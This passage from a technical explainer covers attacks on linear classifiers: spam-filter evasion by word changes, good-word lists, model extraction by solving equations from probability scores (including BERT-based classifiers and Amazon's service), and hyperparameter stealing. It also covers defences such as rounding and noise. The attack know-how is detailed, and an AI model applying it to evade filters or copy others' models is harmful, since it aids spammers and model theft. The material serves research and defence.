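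The spammer first tries to undo the changes one at a time, then tries to replace two changes with one new one. After each attempt, the spammer queries the filter and keeps the new version only if it still gets through. Each success leaves one fewer change, and the search ends when neither kind of attempt succeeds. By Theorem 5.4, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries is polynomial.

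To see why, suppose the total has to fall by u, the message with the fewest changes does this with m, and the search has stopped at a message with more than 2m. The best of the m changes must lower the total by at least u/m. The spammer can't undo any single change, so all of the spammer's changes except one together lower the total by less than u. At least 2m changes remain in that group, enough to form m pairs, so some pair lowers the total by less than u/m. Replacing this pair with the best of the m changes would lower the total further and use one fewer change, so the search would have found this step and not stopped. If the two messages share some changes, the same reasoning applies to the changes they don't share.

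The spammer can still end up making more changes than necessary. Suppose the total has to fall by 9, and the current message has three changes that lower it by 3 each, while two unused words would lower it by 5 each. Undoing one change leaves a reduction of only 6, and replacing two changes with one of the better words gives only 8. The spammer therefore stops at three changes, although the two unused words alone would lower the total by 10.

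The spammer never learns a weight, only that some combinations of words get a message through and others don't. The hidden exceptions that make exact recovery so hard don't matter for evasion. The guarantee assumes that all words are equally hard to change, and Lowd and Meek don't extend it to spammers who find some words harder to change than others.

### The Hotmail experiments

To test the method, Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by the volunteers who received them. Each filter had almost 290,000 yes/no features. One was a naive Bayes model and the other was a maximum entropy model, which is the same as logistic regression when there are two classes and the features are yes/no. Both filters had thresholds low enough to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail, although some of that figure came from the volunteers' inconsistent labelling.

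The simulated spammer used one of three word lists: the 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. For each filter and list, Lowd and Meek ran a modified version of the algorithm 1,000 times, each time starting from one spam message and one legitimate message. The modified version used fewer queries by remembering failed changes and testing fewer pairs, and it kept the original guarantee.

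| Word list | Filter | Changes: median (maximum) | Median cost relative to minimum | Queries: median (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 (723) | 1.136 | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 (49) | 1.167 | 119,000 (646,000) |
| Common words | Naive Bayes | 34 (761) | 1.105 | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Common words | Maximum entropy | 12 (72) | 1.108 | 10,000 (95,000) |
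| Random words | Naive Bayes | 31 (759) | 1.120 | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Random words | Maximum entropy | 12 (64) | 1.158 | 9,000 (78,000) |

In every setting, at least half of the messages needed at most 17 per cent more word changes than the minimum. The worst needed 50 per cent more, within the theoretical limit of 100 per cent. Shorter word lists cut the number of queries by a factor of about ten, but each message then needed a few more changes. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because it had more large weights, so changing a few words could shift its score further.

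The table excludes the runs in which the spammer never found a sign witness for any feature, which were 16.3 per cent of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6 per cent of the maximum entropy runs. Lowd and Meek let the spammer change only words in the body of the message, and sometimes other features, such as those from the subject line, decided the label on their own. They expected that a real spammer could also change the subject line or start with a different pair of messages.

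The number of queries is a more serious obstacle. Disguising one message took a median of 261,000 test emails, which is a lot even though it is tiny compared with the number of possible inputs. A spammer would want results that carry over to other messages.

### Word lists that work for many messages

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, looked for such results with the same Hotmail data. A "good word" has a negative weight, and a spammer who knows enough of them can add them to any message. They measured how many words it takes to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

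When the attacker sent no test messages, adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because many spammers were already padding their messages with random words. Adding common English words worked, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. Evading the naive Bayes filter took 112 of them, and evading the maximum entropy filter took 149.

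Test messages shortened the lists further. The spammer first changes a legitimate message into spam one word at a time until the filter just blocks it. The spammer then adds a dictionary word to this message and sends it. If the message gets through, the word is good. To find the best words, the spammer adds a "bad" word to the same message and checks which good words can outweigh it, ranking some of the weights without measuring any of them.

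| Method | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| No test messages | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on how many accounts the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get ten million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

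The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes before the attacks, missing 31 per cent less spam, but the attacks weakened it more. When the spammer could add up to 100 words from a list of good ones, the amount of spam the maximum entropy filter blocked fell by more than 99 per cent. The amount naive Bayes blocked fell by 63 per cent with the first good words found and by 87 per cent with the best ones.

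Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. After retraining on examples of the disguised spam, both filters blocked at least 99.8 per cent as much spam as before the attack. But the disguised messages in this test used the same word lists as the retraining data. A spammer could probe the retrained filter and compile a new list, so the defence works only if the owner can retrain faster than the spammer can search.

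### Filters with curved boundaries

With yes/no features, evasion can be feasible when exact recovery is not. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that this is also true for real-valued features when the boundary can curve. The paper studied filters for which either the blocked region or the accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Both regions are convex for a linear filter, while only the accepted region is convex for an anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere. Recovering the boundary of a general convex region can take exponentially many queries, but the paper gave evasion methods that need only polynomially many in both cases, when the attacker's costs add up feature by feature.

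If the blocked region is convex, the spammer can use the search from the previous section, which needs on the order of L + √L × d queries, where L is the number of steps in each binary search. Nelson and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least max(L, d) queries to guarantee success, so the search cannot be improved much.

Testing one feature at a time fails if the accepted region is convex but the rejected region is not, because the lowest-cost message that gets through may combine small changes to many features. Instead, the spammer picks a target cost and takes a random walk through the accepted region, using queries to stay inside it. If the walk reaches a message below the target, the spammer can try a lower one. Otherwise the spammer cuts the region with a hyperplane through the centre of the sampled points and discards the side that can't contain a message below the target.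 With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the volume. After a number of cuts roughly proportional to d, the spammer has either found a message below the target or can be almost certain that none exists.

Each cut needs on the order of d samples, and each sample takes about d³ steps of the random walk, so the total over all cuts is on the order of d⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 features, d⁵ is 3.2 million, and for 1,000 features it is 10¹⁵. The method is efficient in the theoretical sense, but few spammers could make that many queries.

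The way the spammer measures cost also matters. Suppose the blocked region is convex and the cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal message. If the filter blocks every single-feature change of size C, the spammer can only conclude that it blocks everything within a distance of C/√d, which for 100 features is a tenth of C. Ruling out cheaper messages in all the other directions takes many more tests. Nelson and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees a cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum needs at least

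((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((d − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For a message within 10 per cent of the minimum, this comes to about 7 million queries with 20 features and more than 10³⁷ with 100.

In *Classifier Evasion*, a paper on open problems, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues describe Lowd and Meek's result for yes/no features as the only one known outside the convex family. They consider linear classifiers with real-valued features no harder to recover than to evade, measured in queries. The saving from their own search is relative to Lowd and Meek's particular method. They do not know whether recovery is also as easy as evasion for some wider family within the convex one, and they ask what would change if the filter returned more than a label. If it returned the total itself, d + 1 queries would reveal all of a linear classifier's weights, even with yes/no features.

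## Solving for the weights from probability scores: Tramèr et al., 2016

When a logistic regression model returns a probability, an attacker can compute the log-odds, which equal w·x + b. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the bias. Tramèr et al. (2016) used these equations to copy logistic models with a small fraction of the queries needed when a model returns only labels. The attack needs neither a line search nor a starting pair of inputs with different labels.

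### One equation for each answer

The earlier example model has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −1. The attacker queries the origin and the three inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

| Query | Probability | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2, so w₂ = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₃ + b = −0.5, so w₃ = 0.5 |

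After four queries, the attacker has the owner's weights, including their scale. Lowd and Meek's method took 38 queries to find the weights to within 1 per cent, and only up to a common factor.

Four other inputs would do as well, provided they don't all lie on one plane. If the features of every input add up to 2, for example, adding 1 to every weight and subtracting 2 from the bias leaves every answer the same, so the attacker can't tell the original model from the changed one. With d features, the attacker needs d + 1 inputs that don't all lie on one hyperplane. Fewer inputs are never enough, because any d points lie on a common hyperplane. If the features are real-valued, d + 1 random inputs meet this condition with probability 1.

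The same queries work for yes/no features because they contain only zeros and ones. The probability score for (0, 0, 1) and the bias together determine that the third weight is 0.5, although the labels of all eight inputs were not enough to determine it.

The difference is much larger for the 20-feature filter from the previous section. An attacker who sees only labels needs 184,756 queries to be sure that the filter isn't one of the altered versions, while one who sees probabilities needs 21 to recover all its parameters. If we divide the filter's weights by 20, each feature has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 10. An altered version then has ten weights of 1.05 and a threshold of 10.45. When no features are present, the original gives a probability of 0.000045 and the altered version gives 0.000029, so one query can distinguish them if the score is precise enough.

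None of these queries depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send all d + 1 of them in one batch. In a line search, by contrast, each step depends on the previous label. The number of queries also doesn't depend on the size of the training set, because training on more records doesn't add weights to the model.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that this attack could let customers avoid a service's prediction fees. Google and Amazon did not let customers download the models they had trained, and a provider with this restriction may try to recover the cost of training through later prediction fees. A customer could train a model on a large data set, buy d + 1 predictions, and then run the copy without paying further fees.

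### Small errors in the scores

A service returns a limited number of digits, so the log-odds are always slightly off. The three-decimal probabilities in the table actually give weights of 1.999, −1.002 and 0.502. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, a study of detectors for AI-generated images, proves a general bound on such errors. Write one row (1, x₁, …, x_d) for each query and call the resulting matrix Φ. If no log-odds value is off by more than η, the recovered list of weights and bias is off by at most

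‖Φ⁻¹‖ × √(d + 1) × η,

measured as a straight-line distance. The factor ‖Φ⁻¹‖ is the most by which the inverse of Φ can stretch a vector. For the four queries above, the bound comes to 4.4η.

The attacker can keep this error small by spacing the queries widely. If the queries used 0.01 in place of 1, the attacker would divide each difference between two log-odds by 0.01, and the error in a weight could reach 200η instead of 2η.

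Avoiding extreme scores also helps. An error of 0.0005 in the probability shifts the log-odds by about 0.002 when p is near 0.5, but by at least 0.4 when p is near 0.001. When the total is 40, double-precision arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so the log-odds computed from it are infinite.

Errors shrink again when the copy converts its totals back into probabilities. The slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, so if the copy's totals are off by at most B, its probabilities are off by at most B/4.

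### More than two classes

In a softmax model, each probability depends on all c(d + 1) parameters. The model's answers give a system of non-linear equations with no analytic solution, so Tramèr and colleagues searched for the weights numerically, by minimising a loss that measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the owner's. With a penalty on large weights, this loss has a single minimum, so the search can't get stuck on a wrong answer. Software for training softmax models already does almost the same calculation, with labels in place of probabilities, so an attacker can easily adapt it.

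The equations become linear, however, if the attacker takes the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, which cancels the shared denominator and leaves only the differences between the two classes' weights and biases. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) use this in an attack in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*. They set one class's weights and bias to zero and solve for the other classes' values relative to it. Each query gives c − 1 equations, one for each remaining class, so in theory d + 1 queries are enough for any number of classes. Yao proves the same result for any set of known features, provided the queries give an invertible matrix Φ.

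For example, suppose a model with two features and three classes has the following parameters.

| Class | Owner's weights | Owner's bias | Recovered weights | Recovered bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 2) | −1 |
| C | (1, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

At the origin, the model returns probabilities of 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422 for classes A, B and C. The logarithm of B's probability divided by C's is −1, which is B's bias relative to C. At (0, 1), the probabilities are 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, and the same logarithm is 1, so B's second weight relative to C is 1 − (−1) = 2. A third query, at (1, 0), gives the first weights in the same way. The attacker sets C's three parameters to zero and recovers the other six relative to C. The resulting copy gives the same probabilities as the original on every input.

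The attacker can sometimes find the owner's actual weights. Many sets of weights give the same probabilities, and if training penalised the sum of the squared weights, it selected the set in which each feature's weights average zero across the classes. The attacker can find this set by subtracting each feature's average from the recovered weights.

The method requires the probability of every class. If an answer omits one class, the attacker can calculate its probability, because the probabilities add up to 1. If it omits several, the attacker knows only their combined probability and needs further queries in which those classes appear.

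The attacker also has to know each query's features, but doesn't have to choose them. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed this on text classifiers built from BERT, a public language model whose standard version turns a text into 768 numbers. The owner adds a private softmax layer that takes these numbers as its features. The attacker can run the public model on any text to get the features, then send the same text to the owner's service to get the probabilities.

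If the owner had left the public part unchanged, the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. Copying a classifier of positive and negative sentences took about as many queries as it had features, and copying a three-class classifier took about twice as many. The extra queries compensated for rounding errors in the calculation. Ordinary sentences worked as queries, so the owner would have trouble telling the attack from normal use.

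The copies were worse when the owner had retrained the public part along with the new layer, because the attacker then had only approximate features. For the sentence classifier, a copy made with 1,821 queries agreed with the original about 10 per cent less than one made by the best attack based on training a copy, which used 67,349 queries.

### One-vs-rest models

Some services build a multiclass model differently. They train a separate logistic regression for each class against all the others, then divide the resulting probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. If σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function and t_i = w_i·x + b_i is the total for class i, the service returns

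p_i = σ(t_i) / (σ(t₁) + … + σ(t_c)).

Before the division, each class would be an ordinary logistic regression, and d + 1 queries would reveal all of them at once. The division removes the information that the attacker needs to compute the log-odds of any single class. Taking the ratio of two classes cancels the sum, as it does for softmax, but leaves

ln(p_i / p_j) = ln(1 + e^−t_j) − ln(1 + e^−t_i),

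which isn't linear in the weights.

Suppose that class A's total equals x₁ and class B's total is always 0. As x₁ goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the log-ratio in a softmax model is also 0, 1 and 2. In a one-vs-rest model it is 0, 0.380 and 0.566. The second step is about half as large as the first, so the attacker can't find the weight by subtracting one log-ratio from another. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for the weights numerically, using the same kind of loss minimisation as for softmax.

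An attacker who doesn't know which type of model the service uses can collect one set of answers, fit copies of both types to part of it, and check which copy predicts the rest. This "extract-and-test" approach needs no extra queries for each guess.

### Tests on local models

Tramèr and colleagues first tested the attack on models they had trained on their own machines. They used public data sets in place of confidential ones, trained each model on 70 per cent of the records and kept the rest for testing.

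The two-class models had between 2 and 112 features. The attack took d + 1 queries for a model with d features, which came to 41 on average and 113 at most. Each copy gave the same label as the original on all test records and random inputs. The probabilities were also nearly identical, with a total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities) below 10⁻⁹. Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 predictions at the time, so the largest of these models would have cost about six cents to copy.

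For a harder test, they trained models to predict a person's race from the Adult data set, which holds 48,842 census records. With 105 features and five classes, each model had 5 × 106 = 530 parameters.

| Model | Queries | Same label on test data | Same label on random inputs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% | 2.6 seconds |
| Softmax | 530 | 100% | 100% | 3.1 seconds |
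| One-vs-rest | 265 | 99.98% | 99.98% | 2.8 seconds |
| One-vs-rest | 530 | 100% | 100% | 3.5 seconds |

One query per parameter gave a perfect match on all the multiclass data sets, with total variation distances below 10⁻⁷. This took 260 queries on average and 650 for the largest model, which recognised handwritten digits.

For softmax models, these numbers reflect the method more than the difficulty of the problem. The log-ratio calculation needs only 106 precise answers for the race model and 65 for the digits model. The 265 answers in the table for the race model contained 1,060 independent values, while the probabilities can determine only 424 numbers in a model of that size. The few remaining disagreements therefore probably came from the numerical search rather than a lack of information.

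The copy should also be the same type of model as the original. Tramèr and colleagues tried to copy the softmax race model with a neural network that had 1,000 hidden units and 111,005 parameters. After 5,300 queries, ten times as many as before, the network still disagreed with the original on 0.5 per cent of inputs, and its probabilities were off by about 0.01.

Another experiment used a copy to attack the privacy of the people in the training data. The target was a softmax model that identified 40 people from photographs of 92 × 112 pixels. An existing method could reconstruct a recognisable face for any of them by searching for the image that the model most confidently assigned to that person. Running this method through a prediction service took about 20,600 queries for one face and more than 800,000 for all 40.

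Tramèr and colleagues instead used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then searched the copy without querying the original again. The faces reconstructed from the copy looked the same as those from the original model, even though the copy's probabilities were off by about 0.001. With the log-ratio method, about 10,300 precise answers would have been enough in principle, since the model had 10,304 features.

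### Amazon's service and its hidden encodings

In the local tests, the attacker set the features directly. But Amazon Machine Learning, Amazon's prediction service at the time, accepted raw inputs and converted them into features itself. Amazon only partly documented this conversion, so Tramèr and colleagues had to recover it along with the weights.

By default, the service changed the inputs in two ways. One-hot encoding replaces a categorical feature with one yes/no feature for each possible value. If marital status can take four values, it becomes four features, of which one is 1 and the others are 0. Quantile binning divides the training values of a numeric feature into bins that contain equal numbers of records, then replaces each value with yes/no features that indicate its bin.

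An attacker who knows the possible categories can reproduce one-hot encoding without any queries. To reproduce the binning, the attacker has to find the bin edges from the scores. The score stays constant within a bin and jumps where a bin with a different weight begins.

Suppose ages 30 and 50 get different scores. The attacker tries 40. If 40 gets the same score as 30, there is an edge between 40 and 50. If its score matches neither, there is at least one edge on each side of 40, and the attacker searches both halves. Tramèr and colleagues continued until they had located each edge to within 0.001. This is a line search like Lowd and Meek's, but it finds changes in the score anywhere in the input range and doesn't depend on the decision boundary.

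The bin edges themselves reveal information about the owner's training data, because they are quantiles of it. If the service sorts ages into ten bins, the nine edges are the ages below which 10, 20, and so on up to 90 per cent of the training records lie. The same search would find the bins in a credit scorecard if the lender's service returned a probability.

Even with a known encoding, complete inputs can't determine all the weights. Every complete input has exactly one marital status, so the four status features always add up to 1. Adding 1 to each of those features' weights and subtracting 1 from the bias doesn't change the score of any complete input, so the equations have no unique solution.

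Amazon's treatment of missing values solved this problem for the attacker. If a query left out a field, the service set all of that field's features to 0. A query with every field empty would return the bias, and a query with one field filled in would return the bias plus a single weight. The attacker could therefore query the origin and the unit inputs, as in the worked example, even though the service built the features.

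Tramèr and colleagues copied four models this way, at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction.

| Data set | Hidden encoding | Queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (2 classes) | Binning | 278 | 28 seconds | $0.03 |
| Digits (10 classes) | None | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Iris (3 classes) | Binning | 644 | 68 seconds | $0.07 |
| Adult, income (2 classes) | One-hot and binning | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |

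All four copies gave the same labels as the originals on every tested input. The query counts include the searches for bin edges, and the attackers reused the answers from those searches as equations. They couldn't send the search queries as a batch because each search depended on earlier answers. They spent most of the time waiting for the service, which took about a tenth of a second per prediction.

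The documentation didn't mention one-hot encoding or how missing values were treated, so Tramèr and colleagues made guesses and tested them by trying to extract a model. The results indicated that Amazon used softmax regression for multiclass models. BigML, a smaller company with a similar service, used one-vs-rest and added features to mark missing values.

Other conversions cause less trouble. Services often rescale a numeric input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The result is still linear in the raw number, so the attacker can ignore the rescaling and solve for weights on the raw inputs. Tramèr and colleagues expected that an attacker could also recover the conversion of text into word counts, but did not test this.

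Tramèr et al. attacked only models that they had trained in their own accounts, and they told the companies about the results in February 2016. The experiments therefore show that Amazon's interface returned enough information to copy a model, but not that anyone had copied a business's model through it. Amazon didn't let customers download the models they trained, but a customer could have used the same attack to get a copy.

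### The services since 2016

Most of the services in the 2016 study have since closed or are no longer updated. Google shut down its Prediction API on April 30, 2018. Microsoft retired its original tool on August 31, 2024, according to its support-dates page, *Machine Learning Studio (classic)*. Amazon Machine Learning still runs for existing users, but AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?* states that the company no longer updates it or accepts new users, and refers them to the newer SageMaker AI. BigML was still active in 2026, when it published machine-learning predictions for the Oscars.

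None of this closed the route that the attack used, since the linear models in Amazon's newer service still return probabilities by default.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, still consider equation solving a powerful threat to simple, widely used models such as logistic regression and support vector machines. They note that for deep neural networks, the equations become increasingly difficult to write down and solve.

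Tramèr et al. report that extracting a linear model takes one to four queries per parameter. That is accurate for two-class logistic regression, where the minimum is exactly one, but too high for a softmax model that returns every probability. The race model would need 106 queries for 530 parameters, or one query for every five parameters.

### Scores in email headers

Two security researchers, Pearce and Landers (2019), used spam scores to copy part of a commercial spam filter. Proofpoint, which filters email for other businesses, added the scores to the headers of the messages it processed. The researchers' published code, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, uses collections of scored emails to build a "copy-cat" model. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could use what the copy revealed to write malicious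 emails that get favourable scores.

In this case, a sender could sometimes get the spam scores without a test account behind the filter, which Lowd and Meek had assumed a spammer would need. If a message went to an address that didn't exist, the customer's mail server might bounce it back with the scores still in the headers.

The database entry calls the copy a classification model without naming its type. The case is evidence that leaked scores were enough to copy a commercial filter's scoring, but not that anyone solved equations for the filter's weights.

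Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed how much an attacker would gain. The copied score was an interim result within one spam engine, and the product did not use it directly to block messages. Most customers also used a second engine, which updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10. It advised customers to reject messages to invalid addresses before they could bounce, and offered the option of removing the scores from the headers.

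Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but these obstacles are real. A copy of one component predicts the filter's final decision only to the extent that the component determines it. Changes to the filter also invalidate the equations, as they do Lowd and Meek's line searches, although equation solving is less vulnerable because it needs fewer answers and the attacker can request them all at once.

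### From the weights to the training settings

Once an attacker has the weights of a logistic regression, they may also be able to find out how the owner trained it. Training typically minimises

L(w, b) + λ(w₁² + … + w_d²),

where L measures how badly the model fits the training data and the second term penalises large weights. The owner has to choose λ, the strength of the penalty, before training. A setting of this kind is called a hyperparameter. Finding a good value usually means training the model many times, so a company may want to keep its choice secret.

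Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, calculate λ from the weights and the training data. At the minimum, a small change to any weight leaves the objective essentially unchanged, so its slope in that direction is zero. For logistic regression, the condition for feature j is

Σ (p_n − y_n) x_nj + 2λw_j = 0,

where the sum runs over the training records, p_n is the model's probability for record n, and y_n is the record's true label, 1 or 0. The attacker knows everything in this equation except λ. Each weight supplies one such equation, and the attacker chooses the λ that fits all of them best.

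The smallest case has one training record, with x = 1 and y = 1, and a model with no bias. If training produces a weight of 1, the model's probability for the record is 0.731. The condition becomes −0.269 + 2λ = 0, so λ is about 0.134. The calculation uses the weights at their true scale, which an attacker can recover from probabilities but not from labels.

Outsiders rarely have the training data, but customers of a training service do, because they upload it. Wang and Gong describe how such a customer could save money. The customer first has the service train a model on a small sample of the data, choosing λ by its own method. If the service doesn't let the customer download the weights, the customer can recover them from probability scores. The customer then calculates λ and trains on the full data set with that value, without paying for another search. In simulations and in tests on Amazon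 Machine Learning, this cost much less than having the service both choose λ and train on the full data, and the resulting models performed as well.

Across six data sets, the estimates of λ for regression models were within one part in 10,000 of the true value. When the weights are slightly off the exact minimum, the error in λ grows in proportion to their distance from it.

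## Withholding, rounding and randomising the answers

Equation solving works because the service returns correct probabilities with many decimal places. To prevent it, an owner can withhold the probabilities, round them, add errors to the answers or limit the number of queries. Each of these makes a linear model harder to copy. They also make the service less useful to honest customers, because it usually can't distinguish their queries from an attacker's.

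### Returning only labels

Without scores, each answer gives the attacker an inequality in the weights instead of an equation. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks on local models to see how much withholding scores helps the owner. For two-class logistic models, equation solving had taken 41 queries on average. With labels alone, Lowd and Meek's line searches took about 2,050 on average, some 50 times as many, and 5,650 at most. At Google's minimum price at the time, the average attack would have cost about a dollar instead of two cents.

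The attacker can also collect labels for many inputs and train a new model on them. Tramèr and colleagues call this retraining and tested three ways of choosing the inputs:

- Uniform retraining uses random inputs from the whole feature space.
- Line-search retraining looks for inputs close to the owner's decision boundary by line search, then trains on everything it has queried.
- Adaptive retraining works in rounds. The attacker trains a first copy on random inputs, queries new inputs that lie on the copy's own boundary, retrains the copy on all the answers so far, and repeats.

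Most random inputs are far from the boundary, where even a rough copy gives the right label, so querying them adds little information. Adaptive retraining concentrates its queries on inputs where the current copy's prediction is least certain. With 827 queries on average, it produced copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99 per cent of tested inputs. It did better than Lowd and Meek's method when queries were scarce, but their method was more efficient once the attacker had enough queries for a line search on every feature.

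Withholding scores made a bigger difference for models with more than two classes, where Lowd and Meek's method doesn't apply. Adaptive retraining was again the best of the three strategies, but it took 100 queries per parameter to reach 99.9 per cent agreement. That was 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 for the largest model, compared with 260 and 650 for equation solving. Line searches did no better than random inputs here, possibly because the attacker had to divide them among several boundaries. Withholding scores did make the attack slightly simpler in one way. Softmax and one-vs-rest models both return the class with the largest total, so an attacker who sees only labels doesn't need to know which type the owner used.

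Later label-only attacks need fewer queries. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* tested an algorithm that tracks which weights are still consistent with the labels and picks queries that rule out many of them at once. For a model with 64 features, it needed 900 queries, which cost nine cents at Amazon's price. The recovered weight vector was within 0.0001 of the true one, with both scaled to length 1. Lowd and Meek's method used 1,879 queries on the same data and was off by 0.665, or an angle of about 39 degrees.

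Withholding scores also makes it harder to discover how a service converts raw inputs into features. Tramèr and colleagues found Amazon's bin edges by watching for jumps in the score, but most of those jumps don't change the label. Adaptive retraining can still use raw inputs, unlike line searches over the features, and it worked about as well when the service applied one-hot encoding itself.

The loss to honest users depends on how they use the answers. A mail server that blocks or delivers each message needs only the label. A lender that sets interest rates based on the risk of default, or that wants to choose its own cut-off, needs the probability.

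### Rounding the scores

Rounding keeps the probabilities but makes them less precise. The slope of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is 1/(p(1 − p)), so a small error δ in the probability becomes an error of about

δ / (p(1 − p))

in the log-odds. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/4, so the error is smallest there, at 4δ. Rounding to two decimals changes a probability by at most 0.005, and each further decimal reduces this by a factor of ten. The largest resulting errors in the log-odds are as follows.

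| Decimals returned | Score of 0.5 | Score of 0.1 | Score of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.057 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0056 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.005 |

Rounded to two decimals, the example model's outputs are 0.27 at the origin and 0.73, 0.12 and 0.38 for the three inputs with a single 1. The log-odds are −0.995, 0.995, −1.992 and −0.490. Subtracting the first from each of the others gives weights of 1.99, −1.00 and 0.51, and the bias is −0.99. The owner's weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, with a bias of −1. If all three features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, this copy mislabels about one input in a thousand.

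Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the probabilities returned by softmax models. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack, and BigML was already returning five. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but they were still far more accurate than copies made from labels alone with the same number of queries.

An attacker can also make up for rounding with more queries. A label is a probability rounded to the nearest whole number, and Lowd and Meek's method works by finding a point where the label changes. A score with two decimals changes at many more points. Where it goes from 0.50 to 0.51, the unrounded probability is 0.505, so the total is 0.020. If the features are real-valued, the attacker can locate this point as precisely as they like by line search and get an almost exact equation. They can also use points where the score takes other values to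 find the scale of the weights, which they can't get from labels.

Most users would hardly notice if rounding removed the second or third decimal of a probability, but those who deal with rare events would. With rounding to two decimals, a lender would see 0.00 for both a borrower with a 0.2 per cent risk of default and one with a 0.4 per cent risk, although the second is twice as likely to default.

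### Fresh noise

A service can add random errors instead of rounding. If it draws a new error for every query, the attacker can send the same input repeatedly and average the answers. Suppose the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to a probability near 0.5. The typical error in the log-odds is then about 0.2. Averaging 100 answers reduces it to 0.02, the same as the largest error from two-decimal rounding. The attacker would need 400 queries for the example model instead of four.

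The attacker doesn't have to repeat inputs. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* notes that regression on noisy scores tolerates random errors because the fit averages over all the answers.

Random errors in labels are more of an obstacle. Repeating each query and taking the majority answer still works, but it takes far more queries as the error rate nears one half. If the service flips 40 per cent of labels, the 64-feature model needs about two million queries instead of 900, by the formula for majority voting. The study needed only 36,546 queries, which would have cost $3.65. It used an algorithm that splits the problem into d − 1 low-dimensional ones and allows for noise in each, provided the attacker knows the flipping rate.

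This noise gives the owner very little protection. The attacker pays about 40 times as much, which is still less than four dollars, while honest customers get the wrong answer two times in five. At a flipping rate of one half, the labels would be useless to both the attacker and customers.

### Noise fixed for each input

A service can make repeated queries useless by storing its answers or computing the error it adds from the input, so that each input always gets the same answer. The attacker then has to vary the input. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes an attack on deep models that averages the predictions for several altered versions of one input.

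Linear models are particularly vulnerable to this because every answer depends on the same d + 1 numbers. The attacker can query thousands of unrelated inputs and fit one set of weights to all the answers. If the errors at different inputs are independent, they average out just as fresh noise does.

A copy can be more accurate than the answers used to build it. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, simulated a linear classifier with three features whose owner distorts the totals with a sine function, so that each input always gets the same answer. The attacker trained a logistic regression on these answers. When the queries covered both sides of the boundary evenly, the answers matched the undistorted model 86 per cent of the time, while the copy matched it on 92 per cent of inputs. In a second test, the distortion was milder and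 the queries came from one corner of the space, where nearly all inputs had the same label. The answers were then more accurate than the copy, at 98 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

### Noise near the boundary

A service can mislead an attacker without spoiling most answers by adding noise where the attacker's queries fall. Zheng, Ye and colleagues argue in *Protecting Decision Boundary* that high-quality extraction has to probe the decision boundary. Their "boundary differentially private layer", proposed in *BDPL*, randomly flips labels in a zone around the boundary and leaves all other labels unchanged, so honest users are affected only if their inputs fall inside the zone.

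Xian and colleagues compared how this defence affected users and attackers, using logistic regressions and neural networks as targets. The service flipped just under half of its answers inside the zone. With 1,000 queries, about 90 per cent of the service's answers were correct, while the copies agreed with the original on about 62 per cent of inputs. As the number of queries rose to 20,000, both figures moved towards 80 per cent. According to *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020), the extraction rate could get close to 90 per cent with many queries.

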